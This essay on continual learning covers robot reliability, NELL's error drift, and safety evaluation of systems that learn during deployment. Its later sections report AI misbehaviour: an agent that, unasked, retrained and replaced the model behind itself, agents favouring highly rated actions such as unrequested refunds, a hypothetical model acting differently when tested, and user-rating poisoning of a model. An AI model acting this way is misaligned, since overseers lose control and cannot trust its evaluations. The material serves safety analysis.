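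Defenders of weight changes also argue that a frozen model can only recombine the concepts it already has. This is plausible but hard to test, because a large model has so many concepts to recombine. The low gains on *Continual Learning Bench* show that current agents use their experience poorly, but not whether changing weights would help, because Asawa and colleagues tested no system that did so. Better notes may well be enough for facts and explicit procedures. The case for changing weights is stronger for perception, movement and judgement, which people learn mainly through practice and find hard to put into words.

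### Products that learn from their users

The memory features in ChatGPT and Claude summarise earlier conversations as text and add the summary to the context of later ones, while the model's weights stay the same. Shenfeld and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that today's AI systems "remain static after deployment".

Cursor Tab, the code-suggestion tool, is an exception, because its developers update its weights every couple of hours based on how people use it. Its task suits this kind of learning unusually well because users judge each suggestion within seconds and a bad one does them little harm. Feedback on medical advice or a long research project arrives much later and is harder to interpret, so the same method would be riskier there.

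More commonly, companies release a retrained version from time to time. Jiang and colleagues recommend that companies compare each version with the last on the same tests, block a release that has lost important abilities, keep the old version ready in case of trouble, and record who approved each change. They reviewed more than 20 models in fields such as medicine, law and finance, and found that companies rarely combined such practices into a repeatable process.

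Checks of this kind can help a system improve as well as protect it. In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, Wang (2026) studied programs that automatically improve an agent over successive rounds. The gains built up only when the programs checked for lost abilities in each round.

### Robots that run on large models

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and an instruction such as "pick up the can" and produces a robot's movements. It usually starts from a model trained on images and text, so further training could worsen its movements, its understanding of instructions, or its recognition of objects.

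There is less evidence about forgetting in robot-control models than in language models. *RL's Razor* trained OpenVLA, a model with 7 billion weights, to pick up a can, then tested whether it could still open and close drawers. At the same success rate with the can, the model kept more of its skill with drawers after reinforcement learning than after supervised fine-tuning. This agrees with the paper's results for language models, but the experiment covered only one new task and one kind of old skill, in simulation.

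The navigation task in Luo and colleagues' experiment gives some reason for caution. The model had to work out a sequence of directions from an image, as a robot might. Its accuracy was 20.8 per cent before training. After training on this task and the other four, its accuracy was 15.3 per cent with GRPO and 73.7 per cent with CPO.

The remedies from language models are harder to use on robots. On-policy learning requires the robot to make its own attempts, which involve resets, wear and supervision, whereas a language model can produce thousands of answers in minutes. Self-distillation needs a model that can watch a demonstration and then act on it without further training, and even among language models, the small ones were too weak at the equivalent task. Replay is simpler if the old robot data is still available.

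A robot can also use notes. In *EmbodiedCLBench* (2026), simulated agents complete two basic tasks, write a short summary of the skills involved, and then attempt a harder task that combines them. Such a summary could remind a household robot to empty the pockets before starting the washing machine. It would help little with pulling a wet sheet out of the drum unless the robot's weights already encoded that skill.

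Checking what a robot has forgotten also takes much longer than checking a language model. A developer can run a language model through thousands of old questions overnight, but testing a single version of the MT-Opt policy took about eight hours of robot time.

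## How reliable a robot must be to learn for months or years

A robot that learns for a year in someone's home has to keep working the whole time. It must charge itself, recover when something goes wrong and cope with worn parts. Learning adds a further risk, because a robot that tries new things may break itself or something else.

Reliability is the probability that a robot does its job for a given time, under given conditions, without failing. Robustness is the ability to keep working when conditions change, for instance when somebody moves the furniture. An arm that runs for years behind a factory fence is reliable, but it isn't robust if it would fail within minutes in a kitchen. Recovery is a return to work after a failure, with or without help. Availability is the share of time for which the robot can work. If M is the mean time between failures and R is the average time it takes to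 get the robot going again, then

availability = M / (M + R)

### The arithmetic of a year

Suppose a robot is equally likely to fail in any hour of operation, however long it has already run. Its failure rate is then 1/M per hour. If we divide T hours into n short slices, the chance of getting through each slice is about 1 − T/(nM). As the slices get shorter, the chance of getting through all of them approaches

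P(no failure in T hours) = exp(−T/M)

With an M of 24 hours, a robot has about a 61 per cent chance of getting through a 12-hour day without failing. Over a year of such days, or 4,380 hours, it would fail about 183 times. For a 90 per cent chance of a year without failures, M would have to be about 41,600 hours, or nine and a half years of 12-hour days.

If a robot fails once every M hours on average and recovers unaided from a fraction r of its failures, people have to help it only once every M/(1 − r) hours on average. With r at 99 per cent, a robot that fails 183 times a year needs help about twice a year.

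| Mean time between failures | Chance of a 12-hour day without failure | Failures a year | Calls for help a year with 99% recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 14% | 730 | 7.3 |
| 20 hours | 55% | 219 | 2.2 |
| 24 hours | 61% | 183 | 1.8 |
| 500 hours | 98% | 8.8 | 0.09 |
| 41,600 hours | 99.97% | 0.1 | 0.001 |

Recovering from failures can therefore matter more than failing rarely. A robot that fails every 20 hours but recovers on its own 99 times out of 100 needs human help about twice a year, while one that fails every 500 hours but never recovers on its own needs it about nine times.

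Recovery also improves availability. If M is 24 hours and each failure means waiting two 12-hour days for a technician, the robot is available only half the time. If it recovers from 99 per cent of its failures within ten minutes, the average delay falls to about 24 minutes and availability rises to 98 per cent.

A very high M is hard to reach because the failure rates of separate parts add up. If a robot has 30 essential parts, each with an M of 41,600 hours, the whole robot has an M of about 1,390 hours and only a 4 per cent chance of a year without failure.

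The constant failure rate is a simplification. New machines often fail early because of faulty parts, old ones fail because of wear, and one fault can cause several failures in a row. Failure rates also depend on how and where a robot works, and *Towards a Predictive Model of Mobile Robot Reliability* extends the mean time to failure to account for operating conditions.

### Early field data

*How UGVs physically fail in the field* (Carlson and Murphy, 2005) reports a mean time between failures of 6 to 20 hours. It covers ten studies and 15 models of ground robot for military work or urban search and rescue, including robots used at the World Trade Center after the 2001 attacks. In one study, robots failed 35 times in 32 days. The main cause varied between studies. Effectors, the parts that move a robot or act on its surroundings, accounted for half of the failures in one study, and the control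 system accounted for 54 per cent in another. Limited radio range was another common problem.

Carlson (2004), in *Analysis of How Mobile Robots Fail in the Field*, found that in the studies with data on repairs, people could fix about two thirds of failures on the spot. In another study, 94 per cent of failures stopped the robot's task until somebody repaired it. These robots are now old, and a home is less demanding than a collapsed building, but the results show that a working robot can be far from able to run for a year without failing.

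Sickler (2019), in *The fake news about robots and their reliability*, reports that makers of industrial robots claim an M of 40,000 to 100,000 hours. The top of that range would easily meet the target of 41,600 hours. Sickler, who worked for the automation company Tend.ai, suggests that whole robot installations may still be less reliable than customers want. Factory arms also do the same few things in the same place. *Planning to Fail* describes mobile robots as generally either very unreliable or, like NASA's planetary explorers, very expensive. It argues that many uses call for robots between these extremes, because some unreliability is acceptable if it makes the robot cheaper.

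### Service robots that ran for weeks

Carnegie Mellon University's CoBots, four wheeled robots without arms, travelled just over 1,000 kilometres through its buildings in three years. *The 1,000-km challenge* (Biswas and Veloso, 2016) largely credits the algorithms the robots used to work out where they were. The robots also asked people for help with things they couldn't do, such as handling objects (Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute, *CoBot Mobile Service Robots*). But they couldn't charge themselves, and their 1,280 hours of operation were split into 3,199 runs averaging about 24 minutes.

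The European STRANDS project aimed for long single runs. Hawes, Burbridge and colleagues (2016), in *The STRANDS Project*, report on wheeled robots that patrolled an office or helped staff and residents in a care home. The robots could work for 12 hours on one charge and dock themselves. Over four deployments they operated for 104 days, and the longest run lasted 28 days. A run ended when the robot failed and couldn't recover, or when an expert had to step in without a request from the robot. The robots spent at most 54 per cent of their permitted working time on tasks, which matters because an idle robot can easily run for a long time.

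An average run lasted about 28 hours in 2014 and about 214 hours in 2015. The improvement came largely from better software, since crashes and frozen programs had ended most of the earlier runs. Of the seven runs in 2015, two ended because of software bugs and one because a decorator switched the robot off. The other four ended because of faults outside the project's software, such as in cables, drivers and networks. The 28-day run ended when the motors stopped responding to commands.

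Getting stuck could end a run because the robot might then be unable to reach its charger. When the robots failed to find a way through, they tried a series of remedies:

1. Wait, clear temporary obstacles from the map and try again.
2. Reverse along the path that led to the problem, using a camera that could turn to face backwards.
3. Ask people nearby for help, on screen and aloud, and keep asking.

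If something pressed the bumper, a safety switch cut off the motors, so the robot could only ask for a push.

Only 900 of 2,288 recovery attempts in 2015 (39 per cent) succeeded. Hawes and colleagues counted an attempt as successful if no other failure followed within a minute or a metre of travel. The robots could still run for weeks because they kept trying. If every attempt had an independent 39 per cent chance of success, at least one in ten attempts would succeed more than 99 per cent of the time. But attempts are rarely independent, and extra power to the motors freed robots stuck on a carpet in only 16 of 263 attempts. Pushes from passers-by also counted as recoveries, so the robots needed more human help than the length of their runs suggests.

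During the long runs, the robots recorded how long each stretch of their routes took at different times and how often they got through it, then chose routes likely to be quick and successful. The office robot also grouped people's walking paths each night. Hawes and colleagues tested how well it could predict a path's group from the first fifth of the path. On a scale from 0 to 1 that combines completeness and precision, its score rose from 0.29 with one week of data to 0.53 with five. The robot learned from its own experience over weeks, though within categories of task that its designers had chosen.

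Later patrol robots used similar methods. *Sobi* (2021) describes a service robot that patrolled one floor of a building during office hours for 16 days and docked itself to charge. It covered 66.6 kilometres in 71 hours away from its charger. Waiting and backing up solved many of its navigation problems. When it lost its position, turning slowly or restarting the software often helped.

In *AutoInspect*, Staniaszek, Flatscher and colleagues (2024) deployed a four-legged Spot robot for 49 days in a robotics test hall and 35 days beside a fusion reactor. The robot walked to inspection points, took readings and pictures, and returned to its dock. If the battery ran low, the software blocked new missions and sent the robot to the nearest charger. In the test hall, the robot completed 673 of 730 inspection actions.

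People had to make 13 significant interventions in the test hall. Staniaszek and colleagues give the mean time between them as 78 hours, although 13 in 49 days works out at about 90. One cause was a bug that appeared only after heat had built up over a long time and slowed the computer. At the reactor there were six interventions, or one every 140 hours. Five followed a fault in a program that sometimes shut down all the robot's software when an operator reconnected.

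| Deployment | Length | Average time between interruptions | Interruptions in a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawes and colleagues, 2014 | 42 days | 28 hours | 314 |
| Hawes and colleagues, 2015 | 62 days | 214 hours | 41 |
| Staniaszek and colleagues, test hall | 49 days | 78 hours | 112 |
| Staniaszek and colleagues, fusion reactor | 35 days | 140 hours | 63 |

Even the best of these rates is about 20 times the two calls a year in the example. The hours used to calculate the rates also include nights and charging. Spot spent only 13 hours on missions in the test hall and 19.5 at the reactor, so a robot that worked all day might fail more often. None of these robots did the lifting, folding and wiping that people want from a household robot.

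### Humanoids in factories, shops and homes

By late 2025 the American company Figure had tested its Figure 02 humanoid at a BMW factory for 11 months. According to Figure AI's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW*, the robots ran for over 1,250 hours and loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts for welding. The forearm, which packs wiring, electronics and three joints into a small space, failed more often than any other part. The company redesigned the wrist electronics for the next model.

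Figure's goals were to load all three parts correctly in more than 99 per cent of cycles and to need no human intervention during a shift. A ten-hour shift fits about 430 cycles of 84 seconds, so a robot that only just met the first goal would still get about four cycles wrong, and would have to correct those mistakes itself to meet the second. As Assembly Magazine points out, the company didn't publish data on how well the robots met these goals.

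heise online's *Figure AI demonstrates robot in 200-hour work deployment* reports that three of Figure's newer robots sorted packages for 200 hours in May 2026 without a hardware failure. This is a good result but weak evidence that a robot could run for a year. A robot with an M of 67 hours would work for 200 hours without failing about 5 per cent of the time. If all three robots worked throughout, they accumulated 600 hours, and the M that gives the same 5 per cent chance is 200 hours. The result also covers only hardware failures, and a robot can make many mistakes without breaking.

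A robot can fail in an unexpected situation even when its hardware works. In November 2026, six humanoids from the Chinese company AgiBot worked a 24-hour shift in a Shanghai convenience store and completed 1,730 tasks, including 147 coffees. Two of the six failed the assessment. TechSpot's *Six humanoid robots worked a 24-hour shift at a convenience store* (2026) reports that the cleaning robot found a full rubbish bin at night, left its route and ended up outside the shop. The robot that patrolled the shelves didn't restock them fast enough. It isn't clear whether the robots needed charging breaks or human help.

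Many such situations arise in homes. Yue gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that works well in a small, clear room but needs help in an ordinary home, where its owner has to free it from obstacles and send it back to places it missed. The owner saves little effort compared with vacuuming by hand.

### Detecting faults and adapting to damage

A robot has to detect a fault before it can recover from it. One common method is to predict a sensor's reading, compare it with the actual reading, and raise an alarm if the gap is too large. The STRANDS software also monitored how often each program sent data, and restarted programs that had slowed down or crashed.

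An alarm threshold is hard to choose. If normal errors follow a bell curve and the alarm sounds whenever an error exceeds three standard deviations, it will sound by chance in 0.27 per cent of checks. With one check a second, that is about 117 false alarms in a 12-hour day. Requiring three large errors in a row would almost eliminate false alarms if errors were independent, but the robot would react more slowly to real faults.

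Some methods let a robot adapt without finding out what is broken. Cully, Clune and colleagues (2015), in *Robots That Can Adapt Like Animals*, demonstrated this with a six-legged robot. Before it was damaged, they used a simulator to build a map of about 13,000 different ways of walking, with the expected speed of each. They sorted the gaits by how much each leg touched the ground, so the map included gaits that hardly used a particular leg. When the robot lost speed because of damage, it searched the map as follows:

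1. Try the gait with the best predicted speed, with a small bonus for uncertainty.
2. Measure the actual speed.
3. Correct the predictions for all the other gaits, most strongly for similar ones.
4. Stop if the best gait tried so far reaches at least 90 per cent of the highest speed still predicted. Otherwise, go back to step 1.

For a gait x, the correction after a first test of gait a is approximately

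new prediction for x = old prediction for x + k(x, a) × (measured speed of a − predicted speed of a)

where k is 1 for identical gaits and close to 0 for very different ones. Suppose the map predicts 0.30 metres a second for gait A, 0.28 for B and 0.25 for C, but A reaches only 0.10 on the damaged robot. If B has a similarity to A of 0.8, its prediction falls by 0.16 to 0.12. If C has a similarity of 0.1, its prediction falls by only 0.02 to 0.23, so the robot tries C next. Perhaps A and B both rely on the broken leg, but the method doesn't need to know this.

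The robot typically found a working gait in less than two minutes, even with a missing leg, because the slow part of the learning had already happened in simulation. The method helps only if the map contains a suitable gait and the robot can measure how well each attempt went. Walking speed is easy to measure, but it would be much harder to score how well a robot with a damaged finger folds a shirt.

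Other damage requires repair. In the example mission from *Mission Reliability Estimation for Repairable Robot Teams*, teams of repairable robots with spare parts were a better choice than teams with spare robots that could not be repaired. Repair has another advantage for a robot that learns. A new robot can load a backup of the old one's weights and notes, but what the old robot learned about its own joints may not fit the new body.

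### Exploring without causing harm

Recovery only helps when a failure does no serious harm. Trying again can't undo a burn to a child's hand or the damage from a robot's fall down the stairs, so actions that could cause serious harm need a much lower failure rate than other actions.

Suppose a household robot tries 1,000 new movements a day and each has a one-in-100,000 chance of causing serious damage. It would have between three and four serious accidents a year on average. For a 90 per cent chance of a year without any, the risk per movement would have to be about one in 3.5 million. Confirming such a low risk by testing, with 95 per cent confidence, would require about 10 million movements without serious damage, which would take one robot about 28 years.

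Designers therefore restrict what a robot can try. They can limit its speed and force, let it practise risky movements in simulation first, or add a separate controller that blocks dangerous commands. The STRANDS robots had areas of the map they could never enter. Such limits reduce risk but also restrict what the robot can learn, since it cannot explore a forbidden room.

Billard and colleagues argue that physical robots should combine learning with existing knowledge of how bodies move and with control methods that have provable guarantees, rather than take a completely bottom-up approach. Their argument concerns control more than concepts, so a robot could still form its own categories of cups while a fixed controller limited how hard it gripped them. But a guarantee holds only under its assumptions, which the robot's body may no longer meet after years of wear.

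### When sensors wear out

Wear also changes a robot's data. Suppose a pressure sensor in the robot's hand loses 1 per cent of its sensitivity each month. After two years, an object that used to give a reading of 100 gives about 79. If the robot has learned that readings above 80 mean "hard", it will now judge the object to be soft, although only the sensor has changed.

Continual learning could help the robot adjust to a worn sensor's lower readings, but it may also make the wear harder to notice. If the model that predicts the sensor's readings keeps learning, it will learn to predict the lower values and the alarm will never sound. Replaying readings from before the wear can also interfere with the adjustment.

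A fixed reference helps a robot tell a change in its sensor from a change in the world. For example, a robot could press the same block at its charging station every night. If the reading fell from 100 to 79, the software could divide later readings by 0.79. The STRANDS robots corrected their estimated position in a similar way. Whenever a robot docked, the software reset its position estimate to the charger's known location, so errors could build up only between charges.

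Billard and colleagues cite work on four-legged robots that adapt their movements in real time to changes in terrain, load and wear. Such methods can keep a robot walking as its body wears, but its categories, such as "heavy" and "soft", may also need correcting.

### One recorded day

A study from November 2026 examined what a robot could learn from being present for a whole day. In *Learning to Live* (AgiBot Yuanzheng Research Team, 2026), the researchers recorded 24 hours of video from an A3 Ultra robot in an office building. They then replayed the video through a system called LIFE, which builds a memory without changing the weights of its models:

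1. A small model, which by default looks at one frame a second, judges whether a new event has occurred.
2. A larger model describes the selected moments in text, with the time and supporting images.
3. Later, the same larger model links records about the same people, objects and places.
4. When somebody asks a question, an agent searches these records and looks at the original images again if necessary.

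The small model turns its "new event" signal on when the estimated probability rises above 0.5 and off only when it falls below 0.3, so that small fluctuations don't keep triggering it. The final memory contained 1,296 images, or 1.5 per cent of the frames at a rate of one a second.

The researchers asked six questions, three times each. In one, a man asked at 12:30 where the robot had last seen his jacket. The system answered that it had been on the back of a chair in the pantry at about 12:18 and showed him the picture. It scored 29.5 points out of 30 and averaged 81 seconds per answer. An agent that used the same language model but had only the raw video, poses and reference material on people and objects scored 24 and averaged 16 minutes. When that agent also received the system's organised memory, it scored 28.5, so the memory accounts for most of the improvement in accuracy.

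When LIFE can't answer a question with its existing tools, a coding agent writes a program that can and turns it into a new tool for later use. In an earlier experiment with office patrols, tools built for three tasks on the eighth floor also helped with new tasks, including some on another floor. The system succeeded in all 15 attempts at the new tasks, compared with 9 of 15 without the added tools.

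The recorded day left the hardest parts of lifelong learning untested. *Learning to Live* acknowledges that replay can't show how the robot's actions would have changed what it saw next. If the memory software had crashed at noon, the researchers could have rerun it on the same video. The study also covers only one robot and one day, so it can't show how the system would handle months of conflicting information. A useful memory also has to reflect later changes, such as the jacket's owner coming back for it after 12:30. The researchers propose deployments over several days, with people asking questions on the spot.

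### Bodies that heal and people who protect

By the measures used for robots, a toddler is extremely unreliable. The infants Adolph and colleagues watched fell 17 times an hour. At six hours of play a day, that is about 37,000 falls a year. Toddlers can learn to walk this way because they usually get up unhurt.

Toddlers' small size helps protect them when they fall. A 10-kilogram toddler whose centre of mass drops by 40 centimetres releases about 39 joules of energy. A 70-kilogram humanoid whose centre of mass drops by 90 centimetres releases about 617 joules, or about 16 times as much. The toddler's body also repairs itself. A graze closes within days and a broken bone usually heals within weeks, but somebody has to replace a robot's cracked gear. Moderate use also strengthens a toddler's muscles and bones, while it only wears down a robot's joints.

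Children also get far more help than the robot in the example. A parent who steps in ten times a day to catch, feed or comfort a child does so 3,650 times a year, compared with two times a year for the robot. Parents also make exploration safer by putting gates on stairs and moving hot drinks out of reach, without deciding everything the child tries. They gradually withdraw this protection as the child becomes more capable. Few owners would give a machine that much attention, so a household robot has to recover on its own from problems that a small child can leave to adults.

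Children often learn from a parent's help. A father who lifts his daughter away from the oven may say "hot" and show her how to keep her distance. A robot whose owner pulls it out from under the sofa learns nothing from the rescue unless it records where it got stuck, as the STRANDS robots do.

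## Errors that build up as a system keeps learning

A robot that gets stuck under a sofa might overgeneralize and avoid the whole living room. It would then never learn that the rest of the room is safe to cross. Any system that learns from its own conclusions runs this risk, because an early mistake affects what it learns next. The result can be drift, in which the system's conclusions or behavior gradually move away from what its developers tested or intended.

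### A program that read the web

NELL, the Never-Ending Language Learner, started reading web pages at Carnegie Mellon University in January 2010 and ran day and night for years. Carlson, Betteridge and colleagues (2010), in *Toward an Architecture for Never-Ending Language Learning*, describe its first 67 days. They gave it 123 categories, such as cities and birds, and 55 relations, such as which athlete plays which sport, with 10 to 15 examples of each. NELL then repeated these steps:

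1. Several programs looked for new facts. One learned phrases that occur with known members of a category, such as "mayor of X" for cities. Another searched the web for lists and tables that contained known members, and a third learned typical word forms. Every ten rounds, a fourth looked for rules, for instance that athletes in the NBA play basketball.
2. NELL accepted a candidate fact as a "belief" if one program gave it a probability above 0.9, or if several programs proposed it with less confidence.
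3. The programs retrained on the enlarged set of beliefs.

If c trusted phrases pointed to a candidate, the phrase program gave it a probability of 1 − 0.5ᶜ. Three phrases gave 0.875 and four gave 0.94, so four were enough without support from another program.

NELL learned its categories together so that each could limit errors in the others. The designers specified which categories exclude each other, so NELL would not accept something as a city if it had already accepted it as a drink. Agreement between programs also limits errors if the programs make independent mistakes. Two programs that each accept 10 per cent of wrong candidates would then both accept only 1 per cent of them.

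NELL's learning programs didn't always make independent mistakes. NELL had correctly classified cookies as baked goods. Because web pages also discuss whether "cookies are enabled in" a browser, the program that learned from surrounding phrases treated "X are enabled in" as a sign of baked goods. It then proposed "persistent cookies", which are files that a browser stores, as a baked good. The program that learned from word forms supported this classification because it had learned that phrases ending in "cookies" name baked goods. This version of NELL never withdrew a belief once it had accepted it.

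To see how such an error can spread, suppose a category starts with nine real baked goods and one wrong member, "internet cookies". In each round, the real members together lead to nine more real ones, and each wrong member leads to one more wrong one, such as "saved passwords".

| Round | New real members | New wrong members | New members that are right | All members that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
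| 1 | 9 | 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 9 | 2 | 82% | 87% |
| 3 | 9 | 4 | 69% | 82% |
| 4 | 9 | 8 | 53% | 74% |

At the start, one correction would fix the category. After four rounds it has 16 wrong members, and deleting "internet cookies" leaves 15 that go on attracting others. More generally, if each wrong member attracts k more per round and people then remove a fraction c of all the wrong ones, their number changes each round by a factor of

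(1 + k)(1 − c)

For the errors to shrink, people have to remove more than half of the wrong members every round when k is 1, but only a little over 9 per cent when k is 0.1.

### How NELL's accuracy changed

Over the 67 days, NELL accepted 242,453 beliefs. Carlson and colleagues checked 100 from each third of the run and found that 90 per cent were right in the first third, 71 per cent in the second and 57 per cent in the last. That makes about 74 per cent overall, or some 64,000 wrong beliefs. Self-reinforcing errors explain only part of the decline, because NELL also found the easiest facts first, which left harder ones for later. Between the first and last thirds, accuracy rose from 92 to 96 per cent for new beliefs about cities but fell from 40 per cent to zero for those about card games, probably because of spam from online casinos. In the last third NELL added 2,472 supposed card games,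 and all 25 that the researchers checked were wrong.

During this period, people only approved or rejected new rules. The team later noticed that the cookie error had caused what Carnegie Mellon's *NELL* calls a "domino effect", and began spending a few minutes every two weeks correcting mistakes. In October 2010, Steve Lohr reported in the *New York Times* that NELL had 390,000 facts with an estimated accuracy of 87 per cent. This suggests that the brief corrections helped a lot, although the two estimates may not be comparable.

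In later tests of saved versions, the accuracy of NELL's most confident new beliefs gradually rose, reaching about 85 per cent in 2014. One early version, saved just after a burst of human feedback, also did well. That burst made up almost a third of the feedback NELL had received by 2014. The next several versions did worse, so NELL still seems to have depended on human feedback.

Constraints worked best where NELL also had similar categories whose members it could exclude. More than 95 per cent of its entries for rivers were correct, but less than half of its entries for "machine learning authors" were. Many of the wrong entries were other computer scientists, for whom NELL had no separate category. It also wrongly learned that phrases ending in "layer", such as "cloud layer", name positions in sports teams. A program that checks only for consistency won't find such an error if it is consistent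 with everything else in the system.

### Bad lessons from users

Human feedback can also introduce errors. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, showed that one ordinary user, who could only write prompts and rate answers, could plant false facts or insecure coding habits in a language model that later trained on those ratings. Because all users share the same weights, any of them could then get the false answers. In a version where the researchers put false examples directly into the training data, the model chose the falsehood in 97 per cent of multiple-choice questions, while its score on a general knowledge test fell only from 63.2 to 62.9 per cent.

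The false examples made up a tenth of the training data in that version, a far larger share than one user could supply to a big company. But Hillel and colleagues cite evidence that the number of malicious examples matters more than their share. Some users also reward bad behaviour in ordinary use. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) includes a real conversation in which a user praised a model for answers that broke its safety rules.

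An agent can learn the wrong lesson even from honest ratings. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) give the example of a customer service agent that notices refunds go with good ratings and starts offering them to people who haven't asked. They gave leading models records of past cases in sales, service, medicine and finance. In over 60 per cent of tests, models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose what had scored well before, against the interests of the user or the company. The researchers wrote the records themselves, so this figure doesn't show how often it would happen in practice.

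### Harmless training that weakens safety

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, but later training can undo this even when its content is harmless. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) points out that methods against forgetting usually aim to preserve task skills, not safety. In *SafeAnchor*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) measured how much safety Llama 2, a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023, lost as they fine-tuned it on five subjects in turn. Their safety score combines refusal of harmful requests, truthfulness and freedom from bias.

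| After training on | Ordinary fine-tuning | With 10% safety examples | SafeAnchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 91.4 | 91.4 | 91.4 |
| Medicine | 78.3 | 82.5 | 89.8 |
| Law | 61.5 | 73.8 | 87.1 |
| Code | 43.6 | 64.8 | 85.2 |
| Finance | 32.7 | 57.2 | 83.4 |
| Science | 24.9 | 50.9 | 81.6 |

SafeAnchor uses Fisher information to find the directions in which changes to the weights would most affect safety, and projects training steps away from them. After each subject, it tests the model on 200 harmful requests and briefly retrains it on safety examples if refusals have dropped by more than 5 per cent. This slowed the loss of safety to about two points per subject but didn't stop it. With elastic weight consolidation, the safety score was only 52.1 after three subjects. Larger and newer models may behave differently.

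A model can come to refuse fewer harmful requests without any change to its weights. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent with 480 billion weights work on software problems for three rounds and write down strategies. When these notes were in its context, the agent's refusal rate for harmful code requests fell from 99.4 to 54.4 per cent. The share of requests for which it produced harmful code rose by a smaller amount, from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent.

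### Why tests go out of date

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) draws out what such changes mean for safety testing. Its argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A safety test describes the model that the testers examined.
2. If the weights stay frozen, users get that same model, and the result remains valid until the next version.
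3. If the model learns during use, users soon get a different one.
4. The changes may affect what the testers measured, so the result gradually loses its validity.

The article describes a hypothetical coding assistant called CodeBot. It might learn from security researchers how to exploit software flaws. It might also learn that people who object to a refusal usually have a good reason, and so refuse less often. Or it might start behaving more cautiously when a question looks like a test, so the test would no longer measure its ordinary behaviour.

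The first three steps are hard to dispute. Transformer reported that the computer scientist Yejin Choi made the same point at Davos in January 2026, warning that earlier safety tests "may not be valid anymore". The fourth step depends on what the model learns, since learning a new programming library may not affect its refusals. But the Llama 2 results show that harmless material can have a large effect. Small risks also add up over many updates. If each update has a one-in-10,000 chance of breaking an important safety behaviour, a system that updates every two hours has about a 35 per cent chance of breaking at least one within a year.

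The article treats stored notes as much less of a problem than weights, because people can delete a harmful document but can't reliably remove a harmful pattern from weights. The coding agent's notes suggest that the difference is smaller than the article claims. Deleting all of them would restore the agent's old refusals but also discard what it had learned, and it may be hard to tell which notes caused the harm. The article also acknowledges that the most advanced models were not yet learning continually at scale.

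### Limits, logs, separation and certification

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes four remedies, none of which it considers fully developed.

A limit on drift would require new tests whenever a system moved more than a set, measurable distance from the version that testers examined. The distance has to be measured from that version, not from the previous update. With SafeAnchor, no subject lowered the safety score by more than 2.7 points, so a limit of three points per update would have allowed every step, although the total loss was 9.8. Choosing what to measure is also hard. In the two-weight model of forgetting, only one weight affects the answer to task A, so the size of a change doesn't show how much harm it does. Measuring behaviour instead of weights avoids this problem, but covers only the inputs that somebody thought to try.

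Update logs record what a system learned and when. NELL kept the evidence for each belief, so a person who found "persistent cookies" among the baked goods could trace the phrase behind it. Logs are less useful when no single entry is wrong. If CodeBot refuses less because of thousands of reasonable complaints, investigators won't find one bad update to remove. Logs also miss changes made outside the approved process. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, from September 2026, describes a coding agent assigned to routine software maintenance that, without being instructed to, retrained and replaced the model that powered both the application and future copies of the agent.

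Separation would keep safety behaviour in stable parts of a system and let only the other parts learn. Today's language models have no such division, and safety doesn't seem to stay in one place as they learn. SafeAnchor normally updates its protected directions after each subject, and when Guo and colleagues turned these updates off, the final score fell from 85.2 to 80.1. The coding agent's behaviour also changed while all its weights stayed fixed, because behaviour depends on the stable and changeable parts together. A separate part that can block actions, like a fixed controller that limits how hard a robot grips, is more promising, but it can still miss harms its designers didn't anticipate.

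Continuous certification would replace a single approval with constant monitoring, so regulators could see how the model was behaving at any time. But testing may be too slow to keep up with the updates. A system that updated every two hours would change four times during a test as long as the one used for a single MT-Opt policy. If the system also learns from the tests, it may learn to pass them without becoming safer.

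Looking inside the model might be faster. If researchers knew which 50 internal features produced refusals, for example, they could check those features after every update, perhaps before the model's behaviour changed. According to the article, current methods mostly describe fixed models and can't yet track such features reliably through learning. Even intact features wouldn't guarantee refusals, because the model could have learned to bypass them.

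### Staged updates, held-out tests and rollback

Developers can also borrow the staged update from ordinary software, giving a small group of users the new version first. This catches common faults but can miss rare or slow ones. If an update causes serious harm once in 100,000 conversations and the first stage covers 10,000, there is about a 90 per cent chance that no such harm will occur during that stage.

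Held-out regression tests compare each version with earlier ones on questions that the developers never use for training. They can detect the loss of a known ability or safeguard, but not a new false belief that no question covers. In the experiment with user ratings, the general knowledge test hardly detected the planted falsehoods. Ordinary questions may also understate a problem. After three subjects, SafeAnchor led the best rival method by 17.8 points on the usual safety score, but by 23.8 points in refusals when the researchers added text designed to prevent them. Repeated use also weakens a test, because developers who keep choosing the update with the best score gradually fit the system to the questions.

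Rollback restores an earlier version of the system. It can stop further harm quickly, but it can't undo harm that has already happened, and it discards useful learning along with the errors. Developers need to know when the error began, or they may restore a version that already contains it. If the system keeps notes as well as changing its weights, developers have to restore both. In a robot, last year's weights may not suit joints that have since worn.

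### When correction is safer than freezing

Freezing a system prevents drift but also preserves its faults, while the world changes and attackers find new ways to exploit it. In the forum post *You can't patch yesterday's AI*, Mcmurchie (2026) argues that people in 2035 will easily get past the safeguards of today's models, since later safety improvements won't reach models already released. The prediction is speculative, but anyone running an old copy does face this problem.

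In June, the US standards agency NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that it says supports moving to continuous monitoring and updating of AI security. This is an argument for updates that people monitor, not for letting a system learn freely from whatever its users do. Developers can keep a model frozen between updates, correct it every week, and test each version before release.

A system that learns between updates can still become safer if people correct its errors faster than those errors spread. In the baked-goods example, a frozen program would keep "internet cookies" on its list forever but add no further mistakes. A learning program would end up with fewer errors than the frozen one only if people removed more than half of the wrong entries each round. The spread of errors is harder to measure in a language model than in a list of baked goods, so developers may not know whether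 they are correcting the model fast enough.

### How other people correct a child

Children's concepts also go wrong. A child who knows dogs but not cows may call the first cow she sees a dog. If her father answers "That's a cow", she gets evidence that doesn't depend on her own earlier conclusions, which is what NELL lacked when its programs agreed about cookies. Even without a direct correction, she can tell that he groups the animals differently if she asks for the "dog" and he hands her the wrong toy. People's descriptions similarly helped the robot that sorted household objects.

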